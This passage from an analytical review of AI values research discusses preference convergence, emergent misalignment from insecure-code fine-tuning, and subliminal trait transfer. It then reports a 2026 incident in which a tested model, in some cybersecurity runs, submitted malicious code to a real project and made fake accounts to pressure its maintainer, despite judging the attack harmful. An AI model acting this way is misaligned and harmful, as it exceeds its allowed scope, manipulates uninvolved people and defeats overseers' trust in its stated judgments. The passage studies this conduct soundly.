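Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more decisive and less contradictory preferences. A model contradicts itself if it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. They also argue that utilities converge across model families as models grow.

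That last finding is the closest parallel to the Platonic hypothesis in the study of values, but it has several possible causes. Larger models may understand the outcomes better, or they may have learned similar preferences from similar text. Developers also train most of these models to be agreeable assistants, which may make their answers more alike. Consistent answers to thousands of short questions don't show that a model would pursue the outcomes it chooses.

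A model's preferences may also depend on the context in which it is deployed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing this context changed a model's ranking of countries. If preferences do depend on context, two models could look alike in one context and different in another, and comparing them in only one would provide little evidence about either model's general values.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found near-zero correlations between the preferences generated by models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The variety of preferences didn't change steadily with size either. Over 20 samples, the smallest model produced 100 different options, the middle one 32 and the largest 54. The study included choices among restaurants and products, where tastes vary and there may be no single answer for capable models to converge on. The result is therefore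 stronger evidence against a general law that preferences converge with scale than against convergence on moral values.

### Similar to each other, but not quite to us

Models can agree almost perfectly on moral questions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and classified their choices by ten basic values. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 human participants.

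These correlations compare ten averages, so they can hide many disagreements about individual dilemmas. If one model favours security in half of the dilemmas and another favours it in the other half, their averages are identical. The dilemmas may also have offered some values more often than others, which would make anyone's averages look similar.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found that models cluster together, but at an extreme edge of human values rather than near the human average. Most of the leading models were closest to a profile outside the natural human range. On the study's measure, models with private weights averaged 86.7% above the human baseline, and open models averaged 42.7% above it. The study attributes this to training signals that amplify the preferences people describe most favourably.

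The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a correlation doesn't measure how strong the preferences are. Suppose people rate tradition, security and kindness at 1, 2 and 3, while a model rates them at 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's preference for kindness over tradition is twice as strong as people's. A model that acted on these exaggerated preferences could make choices that few people would.

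If developers' training produces the cluster, agreement between assistants is evidence about what developers reward, and much weaker evidence about whether minds in general converge on human values. A better test would compare models before their assistant training, ideally ones trained on text from societies with different moral views.

### Bad conduct and traits that spread

Fine-tuning can change much more of a model's behavior than developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This suggests the model already had some general representation of bad behavior, which the narrow training activated.

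Soligo, Turner and colleagues found more direct evidence for this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a direction associated with misaligned answers in one fine-tuned version of a Qwen model. Removing that direction from other versions, trained on different harmful datasets, greatly reduced their misaligned answers. Different kinds of bad training can therefore change a model internally in a similar way. But all the versions came from the same original model, so the experiment doesn't establish that separately trained models have the same direction.

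Another experiment shows that a shared starting point can matter a lot. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference generally didn't transfer when the two models had different base models. The researchers also proved that if two models start with the same weights, training one a small step toward imitating the other's outputs can't move it away from the other, even on unrelated data.

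The owl preference thus spread through details of the weights that the two models shared, not through a concept that any model could have learned from the numbers. Traits aren't confined to one model family. Murphy and Brostow moved directions for character traits between families, but they needed a fitted map to do it. Transmission through unrelated data is evidence that two models are related, but it provides little evidence on whether minds converge on values.

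### Judging that an attack is harmful, and attacking anyway

A model can recognise an action as harmful when asked about it, yet still take that action during a task. *Knowing But Not Doing* found some evidence of this gap. The correlation between the values that models endorsed in a questionnaire and the values behind their choices was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people, so the gap isn't unique to machines. The clearest case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models.

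In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had real internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the challenge that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

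For the October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a summary replaces the model's earlier work. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs, they let the model continue with simulated tools. In others, they asked it directly whether the attack was within scope and would harm anyone.

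With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would be harmful. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Of the other six models in this test, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

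Mythos 5 therefore had a usable concept of harming a real person, but it didn't reliably control what the model did. The boundaries of the concept seemed to shift during the task. The model often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. As the task went on, Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated.

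They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured completing tasks, although they had little information about that training. We would expect something similar on the deflationary reading. If completing the task earned the reward, training would improve the model's knowledge of networks and software, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model more likely to stop when it recognised harm.

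Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

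In the earlier test, the seven models other than Astra had all consistently said that attacking would cause harm. But their behaviour ranged from never attempting a delivery to attempting one in most runs.

A low rate may not reflect better values. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles. The newer Claude models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because the model said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

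The investigation relied mainly on the models' written reasoning and answers, so it doesn't show what happened to the concept of harm inside them. The representation may have been active throughout the attack but later layers didn't use it, or the task may have kept it inactive until someone asked. A probe for harm could catch the attack only in the first case. Researchers could find out which happened by training such a probe on other examples and reading it at the same point in the transcript, once while the model continues the task and once while it answers the question.
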